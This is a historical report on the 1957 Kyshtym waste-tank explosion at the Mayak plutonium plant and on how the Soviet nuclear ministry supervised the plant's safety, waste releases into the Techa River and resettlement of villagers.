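# The 1957 Kyshtym disaster and how the Soviet nuclear weapons ministry oversaw its own Mayak plutonium plant

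## The plutonium plant, its ministry and the terms used here

The Kyshtym disaster was an explosion in a tank of radioactive waste at Mayak, a secret plant in the southern Urals that made plutonium for Soviet nuclear weapons. The tank exploded on the afternoon of 29 September 1957, after its cooling failed. It held about 20 million curies of radioactivity (a curie is 37 billion atomic decays per second). Most of that fell within five kilometers, but the wind carried about 2 million curies off the site, contaminating a long strip of farmland to the northeast. Over the next two years the authorities moved more than 10,000 people out of the villages there. The accident is rated 6 on the International Nuclear Event Scale, which stops at 7, and only Chernobyl and Fukushima are rated higher.

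The plant belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building (Minsredmash), which ran the Soviet nuclear weapons industry. Minsredmash made the plutonium, stored the waste, investigated the explosion and kept it secret. The state did not admit the accident until June 1989, nearly 32 years later, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. Even then, the account came from the ministry's own first deputy minister, Boris Nikipelov, at a news conference. The Deseret News carried a dispatch about the conference from the Soviet news agency Tass in *USSR Admits '57 N-Blast at Weapons Plant*.

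Kyshtym is an old railway town about 15 kilometers west of the plant. It did not own Mayak, had no part in running it, and did not house its staff, who lived in Chelyabinsk-40, a closed city that did not appear on Soviet maps until 1989. The historian Kate Brown explains in *The Kyshtym Explosion* that the disaster took Kyshtym's name because the town was the only settlement in the area on published maps. In 1989, Tass placed the explosion near a different town, Kasli.

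Mayak, Russian for "lighthouse" or "beacon", is the later name of the plant that officials in the 1950s called Combine 817. The plant's city, Chelyabinsk-40, became Chelyabinsk-65 around 1990 and is now Ozyorsk.

### What Mayak made

Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a weapons program has to make it. Mayak did this on one site with a reactor, a radiochemical plant and a metallurgical plant. In the reactor, uranium atoms split and release neutrons. Some atoms of uranium-238, the most common kind of uranium, absorb a neutron and turn into plutonium-239 within days. The splitting also leaves fragments, including strontium-90, cesium-137 and cerium-144, that are far more radioactive than the uranium. Operators removed the irradiated uranium and let it stand so that the shortest-lived fragments could decay. The radiochemical plant then dissolved it in acid and separated out the plutonium,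 which the metallurgical plant made into bomb parts.

Letting the fuel stand before chemical processing also delayed production. Mira Kosenko, a physician who treated people injured by Mayak's radiation, wrote about the plant in *Where Radiobiology Began in Russia* (2010). According to its foreword, managers under pressure to catch up with the United States shortened the standing time. As a result, the fuel was more radioactive when it reached the chemical workers, and they received a higher dose.

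Mayak's chemists had to dissolve tons of reactor fuel for each kilogram of plutonium, and then had to put nearly all of the dissolved material somewhere else. The plant's first reactor, known as A, held 150 tons of uranium inside more than 1,000 tons of graphite. It started on 19 June 1948 and reached its full design power of 100 megawatts three days later. At the end of 1949, the Soviet Union had 19 kilograms of plutonium, according to Chernyshev (2025), a physicist at the Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov. The United States had made about 950 kilograms by then.

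Separating the plutonium left high-level liquid waste, a solution so radioactive that its own decay heats it for years, and it needs constant cooling. The waste also contained chemicals from the separation process. Cochran, Norris and Suokko (1993), in *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia*, report up to 100 grams of sodium nitrate and 80 grams of sodium acetate per liter in the early years, a mixture that can explode once it dries out and heats up.

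Mayak's first plutonium went into the hemispheres it made for the first Soviet atomic bomb, which the army tested on 29 August 1949. The plant made plutonium until 1 November 1990, but its total output is uncertain. Anatoli Diakov (2011), in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, points out that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has declared its military output, so outside analysts have to assume how hard each reactor ran. One set of estimates puts the output of Mayak's five graphite reactors at about 31 tons, out of some 145 tons for the whole country. Mayak still does weapons work. *Mayak Production Association*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research group, lists one of its plants as a maker of warhead components.

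### The building site and the closed city

Stalin's government ordered the construction of Mayak on 1 December 1945, more than a year before the first Soviet reactor, a small experimental one in Moscow, started on 25 December 1946. Chernyshev, writing to celebrate the project's eightieth anniversary, lists Mayak among several plants that builders began before they had reliable data from experimental installations. He counts this among the project's strengths because it saved time. It also meant that engineers learned how a plutonium plant behaves by operating one.

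Workers dug the foundation of the first reactor before there were roads or houses. Kosenko writes that they lived in tents and dugouts and worked mostly with picks and shovels, and that transport to the site included tanks with the guns taken off. Most were soldiers and prisoners. Kosenko gives 42,000 workers on the site in October 1947, Chernyshev gives 45,000 for the construction, and Cochran and colleagues cite a report of some 70,000 inmates from 12 labor camps. The figures may not conflict, since Kosenko's is for a single date and the largest could include everyone who passed through.

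Some of the builders then became a security problem. In July 1949 the Council of Ministers ordered that several categories of former prisoners at the site, including people convicted of anti-Soviet activity, be sent to Dalstroy, the labor administration in the Soviet Far East. They were to be kept apart from other workers there and prevented from leaving. Kosenko found no record of what became of them or how much radiation they had received.

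The permanent staff had much better terms. Chelyabinsk-40 was one of ten closed nuclear cities, by Brown's count, and it offered higher wages, better housing and better schools than the towns around it. In return, employees passed political and medical vetting and signed oaths of secrecy. They also had a separate medical system from the rest of the region. These arrangements would have discouraged complaints, because a worker who thought the plant unsafe lived in a city that existed for it, saw its doctors, and had sworn not to discuss the plant with outsiders.

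### From Beria's directorate to Minsredmash

The chain of command above Mayak began on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, when Stalin signed a decree creating a Special Committee to run the atomic project. The Wilson Center Digital Archive holds a translation, *On a Special Committee Under the GKO's Auspices* (1945). (The GKO was the State Defense Committee, Stalin's wartime cabinet.) Stalin made Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, the committee's chairman, and the decree's closing clause also put him in charge of atomic espionage. The distribution list below Stalin's signature illustrates Soviet secrecy. Five men received the whole decree, and the others received only the numbered clauses that concerned them. Mikhail Pervukhin, who would later head Minsredmash, received two.

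Ten days later the government set up the First Main Directorate to manage the work day to day, under Boris Vannikov, who had run Soviet ammunition production during the war. According to Chernyshev, the Special Committee's decisions formally had no legal force, but within about a week they became Council of Ministers resolutions signed by Stalin, which ministries and factories carried out. He also says that expert reviews were mandatory. The project's own scientists did these reviews, checking one another's work. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the entire project, became Mayak's deputy director in November 1947 while still in charge of the science for its reactor.

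Even people inside this circle wrote in code. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012), a research project on the Russian arsenal, published a translated draft of a 1953 government decision on bomb tests. Some words in the draft are handwritten because officials did not trust typists with them. These words are also in code, with plutonium written as "tellurium-120" and uranium as "tin-115".

Stalin died in March 1953. On 26 June, the day Beria's rivals arrested him, the Soviet leadership created Minsredmash. The new ministry absorbed the First Main Directorate, as well as a sister directorate that developed missiles and the prison-labor administration that had built the nuclear sites. This put Mayak's builder and its manager under one minister. The ministry's name was so uninformative that the CIA at first thought it ran the war industry.

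The ministry changed ministers repeatedly in its early years. A record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1955) shows that the Soviet leadership relieved the first minister, Vyacheslav Malyshev, in 1955. Yefim Slavsky took over from Pervukhin on 24 July 1957, nine weeks before the explosion, and kept the post until 1986. Vannikov provided more continuity, moving from the First Main Directorate to become first deputy minister and staying until 1958. When the tank exploded, one of the ministry's most senior officials was therefore the man under whom the state had built the plant.

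### Units

Four units recur in the evidence about the accident. The smallest, the becquerel, is one atomic decay per second. An adult's body has about 7,000 becquerels of radioactivity, mostly from potassium and carbon.

The curie is the older and far larger unit, equal to 37 billion becquerels. A household smoke detector of the ionizing type contains about a millionth of a curie of americium, so a million detectors contain about one curie. The waste tank held 20 million curies (740 petabecquerels), as much as about 20 trillion detectors. This compares only quantity, because the harm a curie does depends on which substance is decaying and on whether it stays outside the body or gets into the bones.

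The relevant unit for harm is the gray, which measures the energy that radiation leaves in tissue. One gray is one joule per kilogram. That would warm a person by less than a thousandth of a degree, but the energy arrives in concentrated hits that break molecules, including DNA. A CT scan gives the organs in its path roughly 10 milligray, a hundredth of a gray. Cochran and colleagues cite estimates of 250 to 650 rem for the whole-body dose that would kill half the people who received it. The rem is an older dose unit, and for gamma rays the range comes to about 2.5 to 6.5 gray. Chernyshev writes that hundreds of people in Mayak's early plutonium production, half of them girls and young women, received around 1,000 roentgens, which is nearly 10 gray. A dose of that size is usually fatal if received all at once, so most of them must have received it over months or years.

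Curies per square kilometer (Ci/km²) measure how much fallout lies on land. One Ci/km² is 37,000 becquerels per square meter, or about one smoke detector's worth of radioactivity on each square meter. Soviet officials counted only strontium-90 when they drew the boundary of the contaminated zone, at 2 Ci/km². Strontium-90 and its decay product made up little more than 5 percent of the radioactivity that escaped, while cerium-144 and its decay product made up about two thirds. But strontium-90 mattered most in deciding whether a village could stay where it was, because it takes about 29 years to fall by half, compared with under ten months for cerium-144. The body also treats strontium much like calcium, so it passes from grass into milk and from milk into bone.

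### Self-oversight and outside checks

Self-oversight, as the term applies to Mayak, means that the body running a hazardous activity also sets its safety limits, such as a worker's maximum annual dose or a waste tank's maximum temperature. The same body measures whether the plant is keeping to those limits, investigates when something goes wrong, and decides whether work stops.

Different bodies can do these jobs, so it is useful to name them separately. A plant might set its own limits while an outsider reads the instruments, or take its own measurements under limits that parliament has set. Each job also depends on the others. A limit has little effect if nobody measures, and an inspector who finds a tank overheating can do little if only the production manager can shut the line. When the people whose decisions are in question run the investigation, they may still find the true cause,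 since they know the plant best, but they have more difficulty with causes higher up, such as a budget or a production target.

For these four jobs, this report treats Mayak and its ministry, Minsredmash, as one operator, because the ministry answered to the Kremlin for plutonium and a halt at the plant would have been the ministry's own shortfall. Minsredmash could overrule or dismiss Mayak's managers, and from Moscow it might well catch something that a director in the Urals preferred to hide. But a ministry inspector at Mayak still counts as the operator inspecting itself, however capable or stubborn the inspector was.

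An outside check is a body that does not answer to the operator and can do at least one of the following: see the operator's records, inspect the site, publish what it finds, or order a halt. A newspaper that has never heard of a plant is independent of it but cannot check it. The definition also applies to any other program whose operator can cite secrecy to exclude outsiders, including defense and intelligence work on artificial intelligence.

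The Soviet Ministry of Health, which was not part of Minsredmash, set up a branch of its Institute of Biophysics to treat and study people the plant had exposed to radiation. Although the branch was formally outside the operator, it had no way to publish its findings and no power to stop anything at the plant. Its doctors examined patients for decades and held a great deal of data, but Kosenko recalls that they could not tell patients what had made them ill. The researchers had reached general conclusions about the 1957 accident by 1975, none of which appeared in the open literature until 1990.

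## How the ministry supervised its own plant before 1957

Mayak's managers set the dose limits for their own workers and took the measurements, while their superiors in Moscow decided whether the plant could stop. These officials belonged to the Special Committee and the First Main Directorate until June 1953, and to Minsredmash after that. Doctors and academic scientists took part in several inquiries, but only when the plant or its superiors called them in, and none could order the plant to stop.

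### Dose limits and the first reactor

The plant adopted general sanitary standards in 1948, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*, a 2009 review from the Norwegian radiation authority by Standring, Dowdall and Strand. In the first years the limit for a worker was 15 roentgens a year, which Kosenko describes as the figure the plant's administration declared. (For gamma rays, 100 roentgens is roughly one gray.) The limit later fell to 5. It was based on the idea that a dose too small to cause visible injury did no harm. Papers of the time put the threshold for radiation sickness at about 100 roentgens in a single exposure, and the limit took no account of cancers that might appear decades later.

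One day after starting the reactor in June 1948, the operators had to shut it down because several slugs, the short metal cylinders of uranium that served as fuel, had fused to the graphite around them. Workers bored them out by hand. The director issued a special order that raised the permissible dose for the job to 25 roentgens, and all the reactor workers reached that dose before the job was done. Managers then asked for "volunteers" to go in a second and third time, and brought in soldiers from the construction units.

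A month later more fuel fused. The staff in the reactor hall wanted to shut the reactor down, but this time the First Main Directorate in Moscow refused and told them to clear the blockage with whatever equipment they had.

By 20 January 1949 the reactor could no longer run. The aluminum pipes that held the fuel had corroded and the graphite was soaked. Beria, Vannikov, his deputy Avramy Zavenyagin and Kurchatov chose to save the uranium in the reactor, which was all the country had managed to collect, including defective pieces. Workers drew the fuel out with suction cups and 25-meter rods, removed 39,000 slugs by hand and sorted them for reuse. They also took the graphite apart, dried it and put it back. All the men on the site took part, including thousands of prisoners. Kosenko writes that the leaders saved the uranium "at the greatest cost: the overexposure of personnel to radiation".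 Nobody can now estimate the doses, because no readings survive for the different parts of the hall.

Moscow accepted two stoppages, both after the reactor had physically failed. Kosenko records no case before 1957 in which anyone stopped production because workers had exceeded the exposure limit.

### Slavsky at the plant

Yefim Slavsky, who became minister in July 1957, had been the chief engineer at the damaged reactor in 1949. He was a metallurgist who had run an aluminum works during the war and later helped find pure graphite for the first experimental reactor. In his memoirs, which Kosenko quotes, he describes a night during the repair when Kurchatov sat in the reactor hall examining slugs through a magnifying glass. The hall was so radioactive that the staff had "naturally switched off the acoustic alarm" and turned down the sensitivity of the warning light, but the light came on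 anyway. They found strongly irradiated slugs in Kurchatov's desk with a detector, and Slavsky thought Kurchatov could have died if he had stayed to sort them all.

Slavsky rightly tells this as a story about dedication, but it also means that the plant's chief engineer and the project's scientific head were ignoring the dose limit, with the alarm turned off, in the month when thousands of other men were following them into the hall. Either man seems unlikely to have disciplined a shift supervisor for doing the same.

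In August 1951 Slavsky was one of five people who chose where the plant would send its liquid waste. So when he became minister in 1957, he knew the plant far better than a career official would have, but he had also made some of the decisions that a serious inquiry into its safety would have needed to examine.

### The secret medical service

The Soviet Union had a separate medical organization for the atomic industry. Avetik Burnazyan, a general who had headed the medical services of several wartime fronts, became head of the State Radiation Safety Service in 1946 and a deputy minister of health. Efimova (2023), in *Больница особого назначения* ("Special-Purpose Hospital"), an anniversary history of the Moscow hospital that treated the industry's workers, credits him with creating the Institute of Biophysics in 1946 and dates the medical units in the "atomic cities" to 1948. Mayak's unit,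 Medical Department 71, reported to the Ministry of Health's Third Main Directorate, which Burnazyan ran.

The doctors at Mayak formally answered to a different ministry from the plant's director, but they needed the plant to tell them what had happened to their patients, and it did not. Until 1954 the managers of the medical department had no access to dose records or the details of accidents, because both were secret. Angelina Guskova, a physician who worked there from 1949, recalled that after an accident the supervisors sent workers directly to her ward, often the same evening. The supervisors told the doctors orally that the men might have received too much radiation, and the doctors reported their findings orally too.

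Doctors diagnosed the first cases of acute radiation sickness in 1950, in two soldiers. The next patients were a group of workers who had dug a trench in contaminated ground outside the plant and sat on its edge. When they became nauseous, everyone assumed it was food poisoning, and after a few days' treatment they went back to the same place. The doctors suspected radiation only when the workers' skin and blood changed. Kosenko estimates their dose at 2 gray or more. She thinks that neither the workers nor the first medical staff to see them knew the ground was dangerous.

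Slow injury was harder to recognize. Guskova and her colleague G. D. Baysogolov described an illness they called chronic radiation sickness, which follows months or years of high exposure. None of its symptoms is specific to radiation, so the diagnosis depends on a steady fall in white blood cells and platelets from the patient's counts before exposure. The illness does not appear in the international classification of diseases, and Kosenko says that doctors diagnosed it only in the Urals, because of Mayak. The diagnosis had a reasonable basis for the plant's workers, since doctors had blood counts taken before the workers started the job.

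Three of the first severe cases came from Department 6 of the radiochemical plant, where equipment full of highly radioactive waste stood in open trenches. Soldiers climbed down to scoop out the residue, and a single trip could expose a man to about 25 roentgens. Alexander Aliev received 668 roentgens there in six months, over 40 times the annual limit. His platelet count was 163,000 after three months, below the normal minimum of 200,000. After six months it was 46,000 and he went to the hospital. He never worked at the radiochemical plant again, and he died 33 months after starting there. Dmitry Yershov received 172 roentgens in nine months, and Mikhail Gamaziev 198.5 in a year and a half. Both died of damage to the bone marrow.

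Aliev's blood already showed warning signs at three months, but he stayed in the job for another three. Either the doctors did not think the first result serious enough to move him, or they were unable to, though they could sometimes move people. Vladimir Chervinsky, who came to Mayak as a contract laborer in 1951, wrote in 2004 that operators with a work-related illness were moved to "clean" jobs on their average pay and given two months in a special ward and two at a resort. He said that contract laborers, soldiers and prisoners got none of this and that the usual limits did not apply to them. This is one man's recollection, and no official record confirms his own radiation sickness. But another former worker gave a similar account of the soldiers, in which they received 5 roentgens per entry and 45 in three months, equal to three years' permitted dose, before "fresh" teams replaced them.

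The doctors could treat patients and sometimes take them off a job, but someone else then did the same work. By Kosenko's account, conditions improved mostly through experience, along with some useful equipment. The chemist Igor Petryanov-Sokolov was shocked on his visits by the pale young women who handled plutonium without protective gear, and resolved to get them protection. He became known for his filters and respirators. Doses fell during the 1950s, but serious accidents continued. On 21 April 1957, five months before the tank exploded, an accident with enriched uranium at the metallurgical plant exposed six people to between 300 and 1,000 rem. A seventh, a female operator, received 3,000 rem and died twelve days later.

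The plant also investigated its accidents, including one in March 1953. Alexander Karatygin, a shift supervisor, poured two containers of plutonium solution into one, which brought enough plutonium together to start a chain reaction. He lost both legs. The investigators found that the receiving container had already held five liters of solution that appeared in no record, although plutonium was the most closely counted substance in the country. Decades later an unnamed senior official of the nuclear ministry told the writer V. Larin that mid-level managers had kept a hidden reserve in case they fell short of the production plan. Kosenko repeats this explanation, but it rests on that official's word alone. If the official was right, the investigators had found a reserve that existed because of the pressure their own superiors put on the plant.

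### Waste in the Techa River

The Techa flows 237 kilometers from the plant site to the Iset, and its water eventually reaches the Arctic Ocean. In 1950, 23,500 people lived in 41 villages along the river, according to Standring and colleagues. Very few of the villages had enough wells, so people drank river water, cooked and washed with it, gave it to their gardens and cattle, and caught fish in the river.

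The designers of the radiochemical plant knew about the villages. They had planned to store the most radioactive waste in tanks and purify the rest, but the purification process was still in the laboratory when production began. They accepted what they called a temporary solution, which was to release no more than 10 curies a day into the river. The plant actually released an average of about 4,300 curies a day. The Council of Ministers made the problem worse by demanding a sharp rise in plutonium output, and by 1950 the waste tanks were overflowing.

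Until the middle of 1951, the plant did not measure these discharges at the outfall, which had no flow meter or radiation instruments. Viktor Kuznetsov (2025), in *Засекреченная болезнь и борьба за жизнь* ("A Classified Illness and the Fight for Life"), a history that draws on the plant's archive, gives secrecy as the reason. The totals are therefore later reconstructions. Akleyev (2020), a specialist at the Urals center that still follows the exposed villagers, puts the total for 1949 to 1956 at about 3.1 million curies (115 petabecquerels), about one and a half times the 2 million curies that the wind carried off the site in 1957. Standring and colleagues estimate that 98 percent of the 1949 to 1956 total was released between December 1949 and November 1951. That averages roughly the 4,300 curies a day that Kosenko reports, so the figures are at least consistent.

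The first sign of concern came from the medical side. In a letter of 21 April 1950, Burnazyan told the head of Mayak's medical department to watch the contamination of the Techa closely, especially during the spring flood, and to send a first report by 5 May. Kuznetsov does not say whether Burnazyan received it. According to Kosenko, the first measurements of the river water date from July 1951. Neither Kuznetsov nor Kosenko mentions any effect of the order in the fifteen months between.

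On 25 May 1951 a section of the First Main Directorate's scientific and technical council discussed whether the plant could release weakly radioactive waste into open water. The section rejected a proposal to pour the waste temporarily into the soil or a hollow next to the plant. It resolved that the plant must purify its solutions to the permitted level before releasing them. No working method of purification existed yet, so the plant could meet the council's limit only by stopping, but the council did not ask it to stop.

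In May and June 1951, Mayak's central laboratory found a great deal of radioactivity in the mud of the river and of the pond at Metlino, a village of 1,200 people seven kilometers downstream from the outfall. The director, Boris Muzrukov, quickly forbade the use of the pond. On 16 July he approved rules for monitoring the discharges, with meters at the outfall and full surveys three times a year. At first the radiochemical plant's staff took and analyzed the samples, so the plant was measuring its own pollution. Later that year a new external dosimetry service for the whole of Mayak took over monitoring the river.

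A survey that summer found gamma radiation of up to 5 roentgens an hour in spots on the riverbank at Metlino, according to Cochran and colleagues. At that rate, a villager would have received a plutonium worker's annual limit in three hours.

On 7 August a commission of five, including Slavsky and Burnazyan, decided to send the waste to Karachay for two or three years. Karachay was a bog about 400 meters from the radiochemical plant, and no stream ran out of it. Cochran and colleagues date the change of policy to September 1951, but Akleyev writes that the plant switched its main discharges on 28 October, 82 days after the commission's decision.

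On 6 October a second commission, under the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov, wanted to drill into the mud of a settling pond upstream of Metlino to see how deep the radioactivity went. To reach the mud, the drillers drained at least three quarters of the pond into the next one, and contaminated sediment went with the water. The lower pond was close to overflowing, so the plant released water into the Techa for ten hours. The largest accidental releases came between 8 and 12 October. Akleyev traces these to uncontrolled leaks from the tanks of high-level waste. Kuznetsov writes that the plant had stopped putting the tanks' cooling water into the river by the middle of 1951, and the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

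Akleyev estimates that more than 60 percent of the long-lived radioactivity, mainly strontium-90 and cesium-137, entered the river in October 1951 alone. By then the plant's laboratory, its director, the First Main Directorate and a deputy minister of health had all known for months that the Techa was badly contaminated. The leaks were accidents, but the radiochemical plant kept running and producing waste throughout, and neither Kuznetsov nor Kosenko mentions anyone who proposed shutting it down until the new arrangement was ready.

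Kuznetsov's own chapter makes it hard to accept his defense of the authorities, that nobody at the time had any information about the harm such plants could do to people and the environment. The first commissions were working with discharge limits, and Burnazyan was worried about the spring flood in 1950. Kurchatov had also reported on animal tests at the small Moscow reactor of 1946, in which the mice, rats and dogs all died even at low power. A weaker defense is more plausible, because much less was known about small amounts of radioactive material taken in with food and water over years than about strong external radiation. Former operators told Kosenko that they had hoped the river would dilute the waste until it no longer mattered. They could have checked this in 1949 by taking river water and measuring it with a radiation counter.

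Alexandrov's commission carried out the most thorough inquiry of the period. It made the first survey of soil, air, lakes and rivers around the plant in three years of operation. It concluded that discharges far exceeded the design figures, mainly because the designers had not allowed for liquids from draining and rinsing equipment. The switch to Karachay then cut the radioactivity of the river water twentyfold by January 1952, but 100 to 200 curies a day still entered the Techa from laundries, drains and sewers. Muzrukov judged the improvement insufficient and demanded that staff find and punish those responsible for each excess release. By the middle of 1952 he had got the plant's discharges down to 20 or 30 curies a day, well below the level the commission had recommended.

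Muzrukov's record in 1951 and 1952 is the best evidence that self-oversight could work at Mayak. Once the problem was visible, he treated it as urgent and went beyond what the experts asked for. Ministry officials also showed restraint in September 1954, when they kept waste out of three clean lakes by rejecting a plan to add them to the plant's closed water system. These measures changed where the waste went or how carefully the staff handled it, without reducing plutonium production. They also kept more of the waste on the site, where the most radioactive waste stayed in tanks and Karachay became a permanent dump. Wind later carried dust from Karachay over the surrounding country.

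### A ban without a reason

Protecting the villagers required their cooperation, but the plant could not tell them why it was needed. On 12 December 1952, nearly four years after the first discharges, a section of the directorate's scientific and technical council prohibited all use of water from the Techa and the Iset. The decision was classified, so nobody could announce it, and only people in Metlino, next to the plant, largely complied.

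Officials tried several cover stories. Alexandrov's commission had suggested telling people that the river carried brucellosis, a cattle disease that also infects humans, but it was so common in the area that the news frightened nobody. A year later the directorate's staff were told to blame "epidemiological conditions". In April 1953 a special meeting of scientists and managers settled on "acid and salt chemical discharges". The villagers still thought that the river water tasted better than the well water. The directorate's scientists even asked the Ministry of Health to add something harmless to the Techa that would make the water disgusting. The ministry refused, which the health authorities rarely did when the atomic industry asked for something.

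Secrecy also made it harder for the plant to monitor the rivers. Every month, staff from Mayak's external dosimetry service traveled down the Techa and the Iset to take samples at nearly forty points. They had to work unobserved because their instruments were secret and they had no identification that named their employer. Local people noticed strangers hiding by the river and took them to the village head or the police.

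Local authorities made plans without knowing that the river was contaminated. In 1951–53 a drilling organization built a new settlement on the banks of the Techa, and about 1,600 people moved in. In the summer of 1953 the riverside collective farms set up pumps to irrigate thousands of hectares with river water. When the directorate sent a representative to check on the wells, he found that even in some villages near the source nobody knew that the river was contaminated or that they were supposed to be digging wells. Kosenko reports both episodes from documents that the historians V. N. Novoselov and V. S. Tolstikov found.

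Provincial leaders learned part of the story. In June 1954 the Council of Ministers ordered the executive committees of Chelyabinsk and Kurgan provinces to mark out a forbidden zone along the river, and that November Mayak's director met Chelyabinsk officials to organize the resettlement of villages. Village councils hired local watchmen for the zone, but nobody had explained the danger to them, and they were the first to break the rules. In 1956 Interior Ministry police took over under a contract with Minsredmash, so the plant's operator was also paying for the guards. Many of the policemen lost their health on the riverbank. Party committees barely appear in the record. Chervinsky mentions them as the offices that issued passes to people sent to work at the plant, and Kuznetsov's account of the river decisions gives them no role.

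Alexandrov's commission had calculated that the villages needed 286 wells to replace the river. The first 30, at Metlino, were shallow, and half of them were dry. Beria followed the program personally, and Mayak's managers knew how he treated people who missed a target, but they still missed the target for 1952. In 1954 the government paid for clean water in four of the 39 villages. Akleyev writes that builders completed the wells and water pipes only six or seven years after the ban, so until then some of the people it applied to had no other drinking water.

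### The examinations of 1953 and the resettlement

The first doctors reached the villages in the summer of 1951, nearly two and a half years after the first releases in January 1949. Akleyev gives the delay as a year and a half, which fits if one counts from the heavy releases at the end of 1949. A team of 15 from the closed city examined a few dozen people that year and another 210 the next. The head of Mayak's medical department repeatedly told Burnazyan that his staff could not look after both the city and the people along the river.

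In January 1953 a senior official of the atomic industry pressed Kurchatov to widen the examinations, and Kurchatov sent a group of specialists from Moscow. Between 30 May and 10 August they and the plant's doctors examined 578 people along the Techa and the Iset. They found 200 with signs of radiation injury and 54 doubtful cases. At Metlino, 98 of the 250 people examined had signs of injury and 19 were doubtful cases. Complications of childbirth there had tripled, and the injuries were becoming more severe even though most people had stopped using the river the year before.

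These diagnoses rested on much weaker evidence than those of the plant's workers. Nobody had taken the villagers' blood counts before 1949, nobody knew their doses, and many had brucellosis, parasites or other infections that cause similar symptoms. Kosenko, who later treated some of the same people, is cautious about how many of them had radiation sickness. Even so, on 29 August 1953 the hygienist A. N. Marey wrote to Mayak's chief engineer that the only radical remedy was to move everyone between Metlino and Kurmanovo at least ten kilometers from the river.

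Marey also wanted to move the state farms that supplied the closed city with vegetables, meat and milk, because they lay within reach of the plant's waste and emissions. Contaminated food might therefore be reaching the plant's own staff, which he called completely unacceptable.

Three weeks later the director ordered tighter controls on discharges and food and repeated the ban on river water. He acknowledged that the villagers were falling ill from what they drank. Even in this secret order, he referred to the radioactive material as "inert substances". On 31 December 1953 the plant's management proposed to Minsredmash that the state resettle everyone along the whole river.

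This is the clearest case before 1957 of the doctors persuading the operator to act. They could not order anything, but they had evidence, an official invitation and a recommendation that did not interfere with production. Within four months, the plant passed the recommendation on in a broader form than the doctors had given it.

The resettlement plan then shrank at each stage. The plant had listed 16 small settlements to move first, with 3,326 people, and five large villages to follow in 1955. In July 1954 the Council of Ministers approved about ten of the small ones. The government allotted 570 free houses for the families, mostly with a single room. Kosenko describes houses with thin plank walls and ash between the planks, where families of six to eight froze through the Urals winters. Officials told the villagers that the state was merging their collective farms. Those who moved had to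 sign a promise not to discuss where they had lived or why they had left, which also prevented them from complaining about the terms.

On 17 March 1957 D. I. Ilyin, the head of Mayak's external dosimetry service, sent Minsredmash a memorandum that ended the larger plan. He wrote that the latest water and sediment samples were good and that a new canal would help to flush the river. He concluded that no one needed to be moved from Muslyumovo or the villages below it, and that new wells and water pipes would be enough. On 28 July, four days after Slavsky became minister, the plant's management argued that most of the houses were too dilapidated to move, that the resettlement would cost at least 100 million rubles, and that a reduced version would save at least 70 million. It added that almost all the farmers were against moving. The ministry agreed to the reduced version.

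Ilyin may have been right about the water. He was the plant's leading expert, and the river's radioactivity had fallen a great deal since 1951. But he worked for the organization that had polluted it, his own service had taken the samples, and the ministry he advised would have had to find the houses. No one outside this circle could see the measurements. Nobody had explained the danger to the villagers when they objected.

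Between 1954 and 1960 the authorities moved 7,338 people from 19 villages, about 30 percent of the river's population, according to Akleyev. Standring and colleagues note that this achieved little, because the villagers had received most of their dose before they left. The averages ran from 35 to 1,700 millisieverts, depending on the village. (The sievert is the gray adjusted for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches, and for gamma rays over the whole body the two are equal.)

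Most of the people from the upper Techa went to settlements attached to the plant's state farms. One of these was a new village on Lake Kazhakul, which the settlers named Metlino after the village they had lost. On 29 September 1957 the cloud from the waste tank passed over the new Metlino. According to Akleyev, about 1,500 people in the later health study of the 1957 accident had already moved from the Techa.

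## Why the waste tank exploded

In 1953 Mayak opened a new storage site for its tanks of high-level waste, about 2 kilometers from the radiochemical plant. Tank 14 exploded there at 4:20 pm on Sunday, 29 September 1957. In every detailed account published since 1989, the tank lost its cooling, the water in it evaporated, and the dry salts left behind grew hot enough to react with each other. The accounts differ on how long the tank had gone without cooling and on the force of the explosion.

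### The store and its cooling water

The tanks stood 8.2 meters down in a concrete trench lined with stainless steel. Cochran and colleagues describe walls 1.5 meters thick and room for 20 stainless-steel tanks of 300 cubic meters each. Each tank had its own cell under a concrete lid a meter thick. Cooling water flowed through the gap between the tank and the cell wall, covering the whole tank and carrying off the heat of the waste. Gauges measured the temperature and the liquid level.

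*Experience in Eliminating the Consequences of the 1957 Accident* (Batorshin and Mokrov, 2013), a presentation Mayak gave in Vienna, shows the cells in two rows of ten, with tank 14 beside tank 13 and opposite tank 7.

The designers left no way to repair the store from inside. Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin (1995) write in *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident* that nobody could repair a damaged heat exchanger. Some gauges also failed, and radiation in the trench was too strong for anyone to go in and fix them.

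The designers do not seem to have foreseen that evaporation would make the tanks float. A tank under water floats when it weighs less than the water it displaces, and even a nearly full one probably weighed little more than that. As the solution evaporated, the tanks rose and broke the seals on the pipes that carried the waste. Waste leaked into the cooling water, which the plant then had to treat as waste too. It could not treat that much, so the staff switched the tanks to what Cochran and colleagues call a "periodic cooling mode", with the water running only some of the time. This must have made matters worse, because the solution in warmer tanks would have evaporated faster, making the tanks rise sooner and contaminate more water.

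### How long the cooling had been out

According to Batorshin and Mokrov, the gauges failed first, then the supply of cooling water stopped, the solution evaporated, and the dry residue ignited by itself. They blame technical failures "coupled with violation of the tank cooling regime" but give no date for any step before the explosion. *Авария 1957 года* ("The 1957 Accident"), a 2019 study by Vasilenko, Aladova and colleagues based on Mayak's archive, mentions only technical faults in the cooling system. The Soviet report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1989 also gave a cooling failure as the cause, according to ATOMICA, a Japanese online encyclopedia of nuclear energy.

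According to *The causes and consequences of the nuclear disaster* (Ondrejcsik and Vass, 2025), the tank's temperature-control system broke down in September 1957 and too little water reached the tank.

Kabakchi and colleagues describe a much longer failure. In their account, the plant shut down the tank's heat exchanger in 1956 because of a fault, and nobody tried to restore it for more than a year because the plant's specialists had calculated that the waste would stay stable without cooling. They cite a Washington Post article of July 1989 for the claim that this calculation was wrong. For the rest, they cite the same article, a 1989 Soviet journal paper and a 1992 study by Oleg Bukharin. Johnston's *Chelyabinsk nuclear waste accident, 1957*, an entry in his database of radiological incidents, adds that the staff kept putting waste into the tank until 10 April 1957. Naseer (2023), in *The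 1957 Kyshtym disaster*, says only that the cooling went unrepaired for "a considerable period of time".

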